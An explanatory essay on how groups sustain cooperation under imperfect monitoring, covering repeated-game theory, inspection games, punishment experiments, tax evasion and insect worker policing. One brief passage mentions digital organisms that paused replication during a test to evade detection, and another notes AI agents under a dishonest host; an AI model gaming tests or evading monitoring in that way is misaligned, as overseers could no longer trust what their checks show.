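Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals, and payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the course of play. The bound applies whether or not the players see the same signals.

When both players in the trigger example are cooperating, the detectability of a defection is (a − b)²/(a(1 − a)). This is about 4.3 for the plain cheat and 0.008 for the evader, roughly 500 times lower. If the payoff variance stayed the same, δ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.9998 to compensate. Players who met once a day would then have to value a payoff a year away almost as much as one today.

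### Why large groups are harder to police

In a large group, one member's action may have almost no effect on what the others see. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) proves that cooperation then tends to collapse. The proof uses differential privacy, a condition from computer science that limits how much published data can reveal about any one person. Here it means that when one player changes its action, the probability of any signal changes by a factor of at most e^ε, plus or minus a small amount γ.

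Suppose payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1. Pai and colleagues show that in every round of an equilibrium, no player could gain more than

η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

by switching to whatever pays best in that round. The reason is that only the fear of future punishment keeps a player from switching. If switching barely changes the signals, it barely changes the expected punishment either. As ε and γ approach zero, the players end up doing roughly what they would do in a single round.

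Suppose inspectors audit k members chosen at random from n and reveal their actions. Then ε is 0 and γ is k/n. If δ is 0.9 and the inspectors audit ten members a round, η is 0.09 in a group of 1,000, so the threat of later punishment can't deter anyone from a gain greater than 9% of the payoff range. In a group of 10,000, the limit falls to 0.9%, and the inspectors would have to audit 100 members a round to bring it back to 9%.

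Cooperation therefore depends on how much the group learns about each member. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, quantify this for groups in which chance affects each member's results independently. They measure information by the signals' channel capacity, C, which is the most that the signals can reveal about what the members did. Cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, where N is the size of the group and δ is the members' patience. For a given level of patience, the information has to grow in proportion to the group. Random auditing is close to the best way to provide it.

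Without noise, a large group could sustain cooperation with very little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a signal that shows only whether everyone cooperated. If nobody ever made a mistake, a single defection would always change the signal, whatever the size of the group. But if each member defects by accident 1% of the time, a deliberate defection changes the signal only when all the others cooperate. The chance of that is 91% in a group of 10, 37% in a group of 100 and less than 1% in a group of 500.

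Price wars and other collective punishments do particularly badly in large groups. Green and Porter's scheme may suit a handful of railroads but would not suit thousands of farmers. The best collective punishment applies to everyone if the number of good results falls below some threshold. In a large group, the chance that one member makes the difference between passing and failing is very small compared with the chance that the group fails anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the patience needed to sustain cooperation this way grows exponentially with the size of the group.

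Large groups that do cooperate seem to monitor and punish their members individually. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canada's production. It tracks each producer's sales, and it can search rule-breakers' sugar shacks, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. Ratings on eBay and Airbnb also provide separate information about each seller or host, so the information grows with the number of members. The anti-folk theorem doesn't rule out cooperation in groups like these, because each member's conduct can greatly affect their own record.

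### Waiting for stronger evidence

In the trigger strategies above, one bad signal is enough to start a punishment. Players could instead wait for strong evidence before punishing. The Athlete Biological Passport, an anti-doping programme, tracks an athlete's blood and other measurements over time, and officials impose sanctions when the whole record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to repeated games.

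Capitaine and colleagues consider players who have agreed to act at random with certain probabilities. Suppose two colleagues agree that each will check a shared system on a random half of days, so that outsiders can't predict the checks. Each sees whether the other checked today, but not whether the other is really checking half the time. In a test-then-punish strategy, each keeps testing whether the other's record fits the agreement, and permanently stops cooperating if the evidence of a violation becomes strong enough. The researchers prove that sufficiently patient players can use such strategies to sustain practically any outcome covered by the original folk theorem.

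One version of the strategy updates the test after every round. For example, a colleague could keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 0.8 on each day the other checks and by 1.2 on each day the other doesn't, and punish the other if it reaches 100. If the other is honest and checks each day with probability one half, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that they are ever punished is at most 1%. The rule eventually catches a steady cheat. The score typically reaches 100 after about 230 days if the other checks on only 40% of days, and after about 45 days if the other checks on only 20%.

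This version deters only players who deviate in the same way every round. A colleague who can work out the score could skip checks while it was low, then behave honestly until it fell again. The digital organisms that paused their replication during a test exploited a similar weakness.

The other version divides the game into batches of rounds and runs a fresh test on each batch. Capitaine and colleagues show that it deters any pattern of deviation. It also gives players a reason to keep following the strategy whatever has happened so far, which the first version doesn't guarantee. But false alarms accumulate. If each batch has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 63% chance that honest players will have stopped cooperating by mistake within 100 batches. Batches would be safer for players who expect cheats to adapt, but those who worry most about punishing the innocent would prefer the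 continuous test.

Neither version contradicts the anti-folk theorem. Capitaine and colleagues assume that everyone sees what each player did in every round and that players are as patient as the strategy requires. Pai and colleagues hold patience fixed and let each player's effect on the signals shrink. Members of a large group who see only a total have no individual records to test, however long they wait.

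## Who does the policing, and why might they stop?

Somebody has to pay to carry out inspections and impose fines, unlike a cartel's price wars, which are self-enforcing. Inspections and fines benefit everyone who cooperates, including those who leave the work to others. A member who contributes but doesn't help to punish is called a second-order free rider.

### Why punishers lose to other cooperators

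Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox (2015), in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games*, start from a model with three types of player. Let Π be each player's share of the public good, c the cost of contributing, and F the fine a free rider would pay if everyone punished. A punisher would pay h if everyone else were a free rider. The payoffs are roughly

free rider: Π − F × (share of punishers)

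contributor who doesn't punish: Π − c

punisher: Π − c − h × (share of free riders)

Suppose c is 12 tokens, F is 40 and h is 10. Free riding is unprofitable as long as more than 30% of players punish. If 60% contribute and punish, 30% only contribute (the second-order free riders) and 10% free ride, the second-order free riders earn 12 tokens more than the free riders and 1 token more than the punishers.

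The free riders disappear much faster than the punishers, and once they have gone, being willing to punish no longer lowers a player's payoff. But each time new free riders arrive, the share of punishers falls a little. Once fewer than 30% of players punish, the next free riders do better than contributors and cooperation collapses.

Kaiping and colleagues also assume that contributors sometimes hold back by mistake. They conclude that free riding is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this model. Cooperators and punishers can still form a majority if players often switch strategies at random, probably because the switching keeps bringing punishers back.

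### When there is nobody left to punish

Successful punishment can also undermine itself. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, used an earlier version of the simulation described above, in which players in groups of five have one gene for the probability of contributing and another for the probability of punishing. Contributing has the advantage when

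r > 5(1 − βρ)

where r is the multiplier on contributions, β the strength of the fine and ρ the share of players who punish. With a β of 0.8, r has to be above 3 if half the players punish and above 4.6 if only a tenth do. At an r of 4, cooperation needs more than a quarter of players to punish.

When free riders are nearly extinct, selection no longer favours punishing, and the gene for it drifts at random. If punishment falls below the level needed to sustain cooperation, free riders return. Hintze and Adami therefore predict alternating periods of cooperation and defection near the critical value of r.

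Mutations in this simulation replace a player's probability of punishing with a random number between 0 and 1, so drift pulls the average probability towards one half. An ability that needs upkeep, such as a trained inspectorate, would probably decline further after years without use.

### The inspection game

If a group pays people to do its policing, it has to consider what they gain by doing the work. The standard model is the inspection game, which the political scientist George Tsebelis made famous. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive its equilibrium in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

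A member of the group can comply or violate, and an inspector can inspect or not. A violator gains c but pays a fine F if inspected. The inspector pays m to inspect and earns a bounty B for finding a violation. F is larger than c, and B is larger than m.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If everyone complies, inspecting is a waste of money, so inspectors stop. Members then start to violate, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent. If i is the probability of an inspection, a violator expects c − iF and a compliant member gets 0. These are equal when

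i = c/F

If v is the probability of a violation, an inspector expects vB − m from inspecting and 0 from staying away. These are equal when

v = m/B

Suppose c is 12, F is 40, m is 3 and B is 15. Inspectors then inspect 30% of the time and members violate 20% of the time. Doubling the fine to 80 halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The expected fine is 12 tokens in both cases, equal to what a violator gains. The earlier deterrence condition assumed a fixed sanction rate, but here inspectors respond to a larger fine by inspecting less.

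*Higher Punishment, Less Control* (Rauhut, 2009) suggests that this could explain why many field studies have not found less crime where punishments are harsher. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime* (Rauhut, 2015), each side's incentives affect only the other side's behavior, so a group could reduce violations by making inspection cheaper or raising the bounty for catching violators.

Violations become more common when violators can evade detection. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which an inspection catches a violator only with probability λ. In the example above, this changes the violation rate to m/(λB) and the inspection rate to c/(λF). If violators learn to hide well enough to escape half of all inspections, both rates double, and the violation rate reaches 40%.

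### When a larger fine does help

The result depends on the inspectors' bounty staying the same when the fine changes. If inspectors keep a share of each fine, a larger fine also gives them more reason to inspect. *Does Punishment Matter*, which revises the game using mainly British research, concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, but less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law.

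Inspectors who can commit in advance to an inspection rate can stop violations altogether. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends an argument that Michael Maschler made in the 1960s. Suppose inspectors use a randomising device that members can check, and it triggers an inspection with a probability slightly above 30%. Every member then does better by complying. Without the device, members know that inspectors would stop inspecting if they saw everyone comply.

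The table compares these cases at two fines.

| | Fine of 40: inspections | Fine of 40: violations | Fine of 80: inspections | Fine of 80: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounty of 15 | 30% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Fixed bounty, violators escape half of inspections | 60% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Inspectors keep 3/8 of each fine | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Inspectors commit to a rate | just over 30% | 0 | just over 15% | 0 |

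If inspectors commit to an inspection rate, the larger fine is useful because it lets the group pay for half as many inspections. But inspectors paid through bounties would not choose to commit, because they would then pay for inspections and never catch anyone, whereas in the equilibrium without commitment their bounties cover their costs. Von Stengel's result requires an inspector who prefers compliance, so the rate has to be set by someone who loses from violations.

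Policing can also stop because the inspectors run out of inspections. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over four periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector uses it in the first period with probability 1/5. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period and 1/3 in the third. The other player complies while the inspection remains, but there is a 60% chance that it is used before the last period, after which the player can cheat safely.

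Ishikawa and Fontanari found another way the fine can affect behaviour. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection cycle, averaging out to their equilibrium values. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime was usually eliminated by very large fines and by fines barely above the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over when the fine was between these extremes.

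This is weak support for large fines. They work in the model partly because the model makes inspectors slower to change their behaviour as fines increase. Agents can also only copy what others are doing, so a behaviour that disappears never comes back. A single newcomer who tried violating could start the cycle again.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms, norms that require members to punish anyone who lets a cheat off. He tested them in a simulation with 20 agents. When an agent cheats, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent who sees the cheating can punish the cheat, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. Under a metanorm, anyone who notices an agent ignoring a cheat can also punish that agent, with the same losses.

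This can make punishing a cheat less harmful to an agent's score than ignoring one, even when few agents are inclined to punish. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of noticing what another agent does, and punish one time in seven when they notice. An agent who ignores a cheat saves 2 points, but 18 others might notice, so the expected penalty is 18 × 0.5 × 1/7 × 9, or about 11.6 points.

Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it for much longer than the computers of 1986 could have. They found that the starting conditions made no difference in the long run. With Axelrod's own parameters, metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time. Small changes to the parameters, or to Axelrod's arbitrary assumptions, could also reverse the original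 results.

The model also leaves out an obvious type of agent, one that punishes cheats but not those who ignore cheating. Each agent in the model has a single tendency to punish, which applies to both groups. An agent that punished only cheats would lose less from punishing, and deterring this would take yet another norm.

### Paying for punishment in advance

A group can instead collect a fee for punishment before anyone has cheated. This exposes second-order free riders at once, because they haven't paid. Under peer punishment, they look the same as punishers whenever everyone contributes.

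Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, modelled such a fund for players on a square grid who interact with their neighbours in groups of five. Paying the fee leaves a contributor better off only if the fine for not paying is larger than the fee. Perc set the fee at 1 and fined contributors who didn't pay half as much as free riders. With a multiplier of 4, non-payers eliminated payers when the fine for free riders was 1.99, and payers eliminated non-payers when it was 2.01.

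Without punishment, contributors on this grid survive only if the multiplier is above 3.74. Once the fine was high enough for payers to win, they also survived at lower multipliers, and the larger the fine, the lower the multiplier could be.

The fund also has to cover its costs, which in Perc's model equal the full amount of every fine it imposes. With a fee of 1 and no non-payers left, it breaks even at a fine of 2 if a third of the population free rides. At a fine just above 1, it breaks even with almost half free riding. Perc found that the fund always ran a deficit where non-payers survived, which makes them a greater threat to it than the free riders.

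The fund in this model never makes a mistake and keeps fining people even when it can't afford to. Real funds would stop when the money ran out. An evader who could forge proof of payment would escape both fines, so paying in advance still depends on accurate monitoring.

### Keeping punishers together

Punishers can also win without fining second-order free riders, if players interact only with their neighbours. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) studied a similar grid with a multiplier of 3.5. Punishers and other contributors form separate clusters there, so they rarely compete directly. Free riders invade the other contributors' clusters. If the fine is large enough, punishers then take that territory from the free riders.

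How large a fine punishers need depends on what punishing costs them. If punishing costs more than 0.51 times as much as contributing, raising the fine moves the population abruptly from all free riders to all punishers. At most lower costs, punishers and free riders coexist over a range of fines.

Space also changes the problem of drift. Helbing and colleagues started one simulation with 60% punishers, 40% contributors who did not punish, and no free riders. The proportions barely changed for a long time, because the two types earned the same. When agents randomly changed strategy at a rate of one in a million, punishers quickly took over, because the occasional free riders destroyed clusters that could not defend themselves. In a population that mixes freely, each new wave of free riders instead reduces the share of punishers.

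However, too many random changes break up the clusters. When the fine and the cost of punishing were both 0.6, punishers dominated at rates of up to about one in 1,000, but free riders took over almost completely at about one in 100. Larger fines let punishers withstand a higher rate, but only up to a limit.

Cooperation can survive without fixed neighbours. Kaiping and colleagues divided a population into groups and let players migrate between them, with more successful players migrating more. Free riders had the advantage within every group, but cooperation was still common overall because cooperative groups grew and spread. Neither result applies to a population in which anyone can deal with anyone else.

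### Dedicated monitors

Many societies leave policing to specialists. Kaiping and colleagues replaced ordinary punishers with monitors, who fine free riders and also force them to contribute. Monitors increased cooperation in a single mixed population but reduced it when groups competed. A likely reason is that forced contributions make groups with many free riders more productive, so cooperative groups have less of an advantage over them.

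Cooperation also depends on how the group pays its specialist punishers. Compulsory payments from contributors to punishers supported cooperation, and voluntary ones did worse. This is consistent with second-order free riding, since a member can leave a voluntary payment to others. Punishers who keep part of the fines can even invade a population of free riders, but their income falls as free riders become rarer.

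Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015), in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*, considered outside monitors who check a group with some probability and fine every member if they find a single free rider. The fine may provoke contributors to punish the free riders. In groups of five, with a multiplier of 3 and each contribution and fine set at 1, full cooperation is stable if monitors check more than 40% of the time. If contributors punish free riders half the time after a group fine, checking just over 13% of the time is enough.

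Full defection is also stable in this model, no matter how often the monitors check, so a group that starts with too few contributors stays uncooperative. More frequent checks helped contributors more than larger fines did. The lower threshold may be optimistic, because every contributor in the model is equally willing to punish and there are no second-order free riders to undermine that willingness.

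### When cheats punish cooperators

The punishers discussed so far have all been cooperators, but free riders can punish too. In experiments, some people fine those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. One might expect this to let free riders win easily, since they keep what they would have contributed and also reduce the contributors' earnings.

In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) studied antisocial punishment on a grid with punishing and non-punishing versions of both contributors and free riders. Punishment cost the same and imposed the same fine whoever used it. With a multiplier of 3.8, at which contributors can survive without punishment, antisocial punishers survived only in a tiny range of costs and fines.

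With a multiplier of 3, contributors need punishment to survive. When the only types were punishing contributors and punishing free riders (antisocial punishers), the free riders won at every punishment cost and fine. Adding free riders who didn't punish could reverse this result. Near contributors, these free riders earned more than the antisocial punishers because they didn't pay to punish. They formed a thin layer around each cluster of punishing contributors and spread outward into the antisocial punishers' territory, while the punishing contributors followed and replaced them from the inside. At a fine of 0.8 and a punishment cost of 0.36, the punishing contributors eventually took over the whole grid.

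The cost of punishing has to be high enough for this to work, because antisocial punishers can win if they lose little by punishing. At a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, the three types replaced one another in cycles and none died out. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, free riders win anyway.

The escape is also fragile. On a grid of 640,000 players, a single small cluster of punishing contributors survived the early stages, and in a smaller population it could easily have died out by chance. In a population that mixes freely, no layers protect anyone, so contributors win only if the multiplier is greater than the size of the group, in which case players get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

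### Dishonest enforcers

An enforcer who takes bribes or protects friends poses a different problem from one who does too little. In the earlier example, where enforcers sanction 50% of plain cheats and 5% of honest members, a fine of 27 is enough to deter plain cheating. If the enforcers do half as much work, both rates halve, and a fine of 54 is enough.

If the enforcers never sanction their friends, the friends pay nothing whether they comply or cheat, so no fine can deter them. If the enforcers still fine 5% of other honest members by mistake, a larger fine only increases what honest members lose.

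Larger fines also leave more room for bribes. In the inspection game above, an inspector earns 15 tokens for reporting a violator, who would then pay 40. Any bribe between 15 and 40 leaves both better off, and doubling the fine raises the upper limit to 80. A bounty larger than the fine would eliminate that range, but it would also encourage inspectors to invent violations.

The effect of penalties for bribery also depends on who is punished. Spengler (2012) modelled a briber, an official and an inspector. Harsher penalties for the briber reduced bribes, but officials became so much more willing to return the favour that corruption increased overall. Harsher penalties for the official led to more bribes but less corruption, because officials returned fewer favours.

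Someone still has to impose those penalties. Enforcers can police one another, as in the model by Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, but that requires more than one enforcer. A society of AI agents under a single dishonest host would not meet that requirement.

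## What do people do when enforcement has gaps or makes mistakes?

The best-known experiments on punishment gave players accurate information about one another. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished mainly free riders and that groups cooperated more when they could punish. Two years later they ran a stricter test in which 240 students in Zurich played a four-player public goods game for six rounds with punishment and six without, and no two students met twice. A player could spend one token to remove three from another player.

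In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and rose in the rounds with it. The punishers didn't benefit from this, because groups changed every round and a reformed free rider would be contributing to someone else's group. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish largely out of anger at free riders, which would explain why they punish when the agents in the previous section's models often don't.

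### Punishing on bad evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested unreliable information by having 192 people in Bonn play the same game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. After each round, every player got a separate report of what each of the others had contributed. The reports were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and a wrong report showed a random number. Some groups with 50% accurate reports could not punish.

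Suppose players punish anyone whose reported contribution is below 10. With 90% accurate reports, each player would punish a full contributor 5% of the time and a complete free rider about 95% of the time. With 50% accurate reports, the figures would be 25% and 73%. A full contributor would then have a 58% chance of being fined by at least one of the other three players.

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished more when they knew that the reports were unreliable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Players took 13% of their opportunities to punish when reports were accurate and 25% when reports were 50% accurate, although each punishment was slightly milder in the second case.

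The table shows the results. The last row uses data from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. The possible gain is the difference between what players earn if everyone contributes everything and what they earn if nobody contributes or punishes.

| Punishment | Accuracy of reports | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain, rounds 6–10 |
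|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| Yes | 90% | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| Yes | 50% | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| No | 50% | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |
| No | 100% | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |

When reports were 90% accurate, people contributed almost as much as when reports were perfect, but they had to keep punishing to achieve this. By the second half of the game, they were not clearly better off than groups that couldn't punish. When reports were 50% accurate, people were much worse off than groups that couldn't punish, although any of them could have stopped punishing.

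Much of the harm came from how contributors reacted to punishment. Each punishment point raised a player's next contribution by about 0.7 tokens if they had given less than the group average, but lowered it by about 0.5 if they had given the average or more. On those figures, punishment raises contributions only if at least 39% of the points go to below-average contributors. Players reacted much the same way whether the reports were accurate or not, so they didn't seem to make allowances for honest mistakes.

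The deterrence condition leaves out this harm from false sanctions. In that condition, the prospect of a wrongful fine makes complying less attractive to everyone. Here, wrongful fines also changed the behaviour of the people who had been complying.

### Heavier fines

Under the deterrence condition, a group can make up for unreliable evidence with a larger fine. The players in Bonn instead punished more often but less severely. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested what happens when each punishment does more damage.

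The experiment had 339 participants in Sydney, who played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which paid 10 tokens to every member. Everyone earned 30 tokens if all three contributed and 20 if nobody did. In half of the treatments, the public record showed 10% of contributions as no contribution. It never showed a free rider as a contributor, so all of its errors were false alarms. Regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target for each token spent, and strong punishment took 6.

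| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With a noisy record and regular punishment, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, and less than players with a noisy record and no punishment. The second difference is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions but not in a simpler comparison of group averages, so it is less certain than the loss in Bonn.

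Larger fines raised contributions nearly to the level reached with an accurate record. But players kept punishing throughout the game, and the resulting losses cancelled most of the benefit. They did not clearly earn more than groups that couldn't punish at all.

Contributors who were fined after a false record reduced their contributions less than other fined contributors. Players could see their own record, so they may have understood why they were fined. If so, telling people why they were sanctioned might limit the damage from mistakes.

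Groups can also change who decides on punishment. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) tested letting members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with or without noise, mainly because it curbed the punishment of contributors. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) instead tested giving one player the sole power to punish. This ended the punishment of contributors but did not increase cooperation.

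Gaps in enforcement can be as damaging as mistakes. Sousa (2010) ran a public goods game in which the punishments players chose might not be carried out. When punishments were rarely carried out, the threat of them did not raise cooperation. Sousa concludes that people have to see punishment happen before they fear it.

### Fining people for contributing

Players sometimes punish contributors on purpose. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with accurate information in 16 groups of participants around the world. People in some places punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. The chance to punish could fail to raise cooperation in those places. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

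Spiteful fines weaken deterrence just as mistaken ones do. The models described above cover the conditions under which antisocial punishers can survive. Herrmann and colleagues found more of these punishers in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

With only 16 groups, it is hard to say which feature of a society matters. The economist Herbert Gintis connected the results with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on political rights and still had little antisocial punishment. Bonn also had little, so false reports probably caused most of the wrongful fines in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment. The same false reports might do more harm where people also fine contributors deliberately.

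### Taxes that others report

None of these experiments let players choose to hide. Taxpayers can hide income, and how easily they can do it depends on where the income comes from. An employer tells the tax authority what it paid each worker, whereas a self-employed plumber may be the only person who knows what all the customers paid.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, Henrik Kleven and colleagues compared tax evasion in Denmark on income that third parties report and income that people report themselves. They had the authorities thoroughly audit a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. In the working paper, the evasion rate was 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. Since third parties report 95% of all income, these rates imply that people evade tax on about 2% of their income overall, and that nearly nine-tenths of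 this is self-reported income.

The following year, the researchers sent some people letters warning of a possible audit. The letters raised self-reported income, and raised it more when the stated chance of an audit was higher. An audit the year before also raised it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little tax mostly because they can't, rather than because they don't want to.

The American figures follow the same pattern. The IRS, the federal tax authority, sorts income by how visible it is.

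| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Reported by a third party, with tax withheld | 1% |
| Reported by a third party, no tax withheld | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | 55% |

Withholding is a form of prevention, because an employer deducts the tax before paying the worker. Third-party reporting instead makes a false return easy to detect. Most of the drop in misreporting comes with reporting, so detection seems to reduce misreporting more than prevention does, even when people still pay the tax themselves.

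These percentages are fairly old. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS's latest projections, for 2022, still draw on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by mid-November 2026.

Misreporting also includes honest mistakes, so it would be wrong to treat the whole 55% as cheating. The IRS projects that Americans understated their 2022 taxes by $539 billion. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, estimates that fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The two estimates cover different years and kinds of loss, so the difference between them isn't the amount of honest error.

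People who want to evade tax may prefer work that lets them do it, so some of the gap in evasion between visible and hidden income could reflect who earns it. The Danish letters are better evidence that detection itself matters, because the researchers chose at random who received them.

### Contributing when free riding is safe

In both countries, people still report a good deal of the income that is hard to check. They might do this out of honesty or out of fear of being caught. Taxpayers may overestimate their chance of an audit, or suspect that a customer's records would reveal what they left out.

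Laboratory games without punishment rule out that kind of fear. The players in Bonn who could not be fined still contributed about 9 of their 20 tokens. Players in Sydney contributed less over 50 rounds, but they still contributed something.

Even so, they may have cared only about their own earnings. Grechenig and colleagues note that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do so. A selfish player who knows this has a reason to contribute early in the game, so that the conditional cooperators keep contributing, and then stop near the end.

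Playing only once removes that reason. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked participants in a one-round game how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Half would contribute more if the others did. About a third would contribute nothing, regardless of what the others did. The purely selfish model therefore describes a substantial minority of people fairly well, but not the majority.

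Players in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment also often contributed when fines were too small to make contributing pay. Contributing cost a player 10 tokens a round. With an accurate record and strong punishment, free riders lost about 10 tokens a round to fines and contributors about 2. That difference of about 8 tokens didn't quite cover the cost of contributing, yet players contributed 88% of the time. With regular punishment, the difference was only about 3 tokens, and players still contributed 62% of the time.

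Self-interest could explain some of this. A free rider in a cooperative group may have faced heavier fines than the average free rider, and might also have expected the others to stop contributing. But the fines probably also signaled disapproval, or reassured conditional cooperators that free riders would be punished.

### Patrolling a forest

Conditional cooperators may also be the people who do the monitoring. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a shared forest. Members benefit from a healthy forest, but each can gain by taking more wood than the rules allow.

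The researchers had members play an anonymous public goods game to identify conditional cooperators. They also surveyed members about the time they spent patrolling the forest, and measured the condition of the trees. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol.

This helps with the second-order free-rider problem, because some people policed these forests even though they could have left it to others. The sanction rate then depends partly on what kind of people belong to the group, instead of being fixed by an outside authority.

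The study shows that behaviour in a short game with small stakes can be related to how people treat a resource they depend on. It can't show that conditional cooperators caused the forests to do well, because nobody assigned people to groups at random, and living beside a well-managed forest might itself make people more willing to cooperate.

### How far inner motives protect a group

Inner motives can be added to the evasion condition. Suppose that an agent who cheats feels guilt worth m tokens, whether or not anyone finds out. Evading then does better than complying only if

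c − k − m > (e − q)F

In the earlier example with a fine of 40, an evader expected to lose 8 tokens and a contributor 14, so guilt worth more than 6 tokens would keep someone honest. Without guilt, the fine would have to rise to 160. Better hiding doesn't reduce guilt (m), so guilt still deters people whom the enforcers would never catch.

Conditional cooperators feel less guilt about evading when others cheat. Suppose this guilt, m, is 10 tokens multiplied by the share of members who comply, and a third of the group feels no guilt and always evades. If everyone else complies, m is about 6.7, which is just enough to keep them complying. If 45% of the group felt no guilt, m would be at most 5.5, and the other 55% would start to evade too, even though neither they nor the enforcers had changed.

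These members respond to how many people they think comply, so hidden cheating may discourage them less than open cheating, at least until somebody exposes it. The experiments provide little evidence on this. Unreliable reports made no difference to contributions in Bonn when there was no punishment, but the false reports there averaged about 10 tokens, so they didn't make others look worse than they were. The false records in Sydney did make others look worse, and contributions without punishment were lower (4.0 tokens against 5.6), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

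Enforcement can also weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. Grechenig and colleagues cite research on tax morale suggesting that people become less willing to pay taxes if the authorities treat them disrespectfully. They recommend high standards of proof, and no sanctions where the evidence is poor. That seems right for peer punishment, where people punish readily on weak evidence, but less clearly right for taxes, where the authority can often get better evidence by having a third party report the income.

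Guilt also doesn't change what anyone earns. In the example, an evader still earns 6 tokens more than a contributor, so people who copy whoever earns most would copy the evader. Conditional cooperators might stop contributing without copying anyone, because they see others holding back. Either process could explain what happened in the Sydney groups that had no punishment. Many began with at least one contributor, but over the 50 rounds more and more of them came to have none.

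## How do insect colonies police their workers, and which cheats get through?

A honeybee colony has one queen and up to 50,000 workers, which are her daughters. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If one of these eggs survives, the rest of the colony raises the worker's son. Yet only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers eat nearly all the eggs that workers lay, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

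Eating a worker's egg prevents her from producing a son, but this still depends on detection, because workers have to tell other workers' eggs from the queen's.

### How well workers recognise the eggs

In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybees distinguish worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides by Ratnieks, describes the method. The researchers took eggs from a colony with a queen and from a queenless colony where workers were laying. They moved both kinds into neighbouring cells of one comb and put the comb in a third colony. An hour later many of the worker-laid eggs had gone, while the queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies they tested discriminated against worker-laid eggs.

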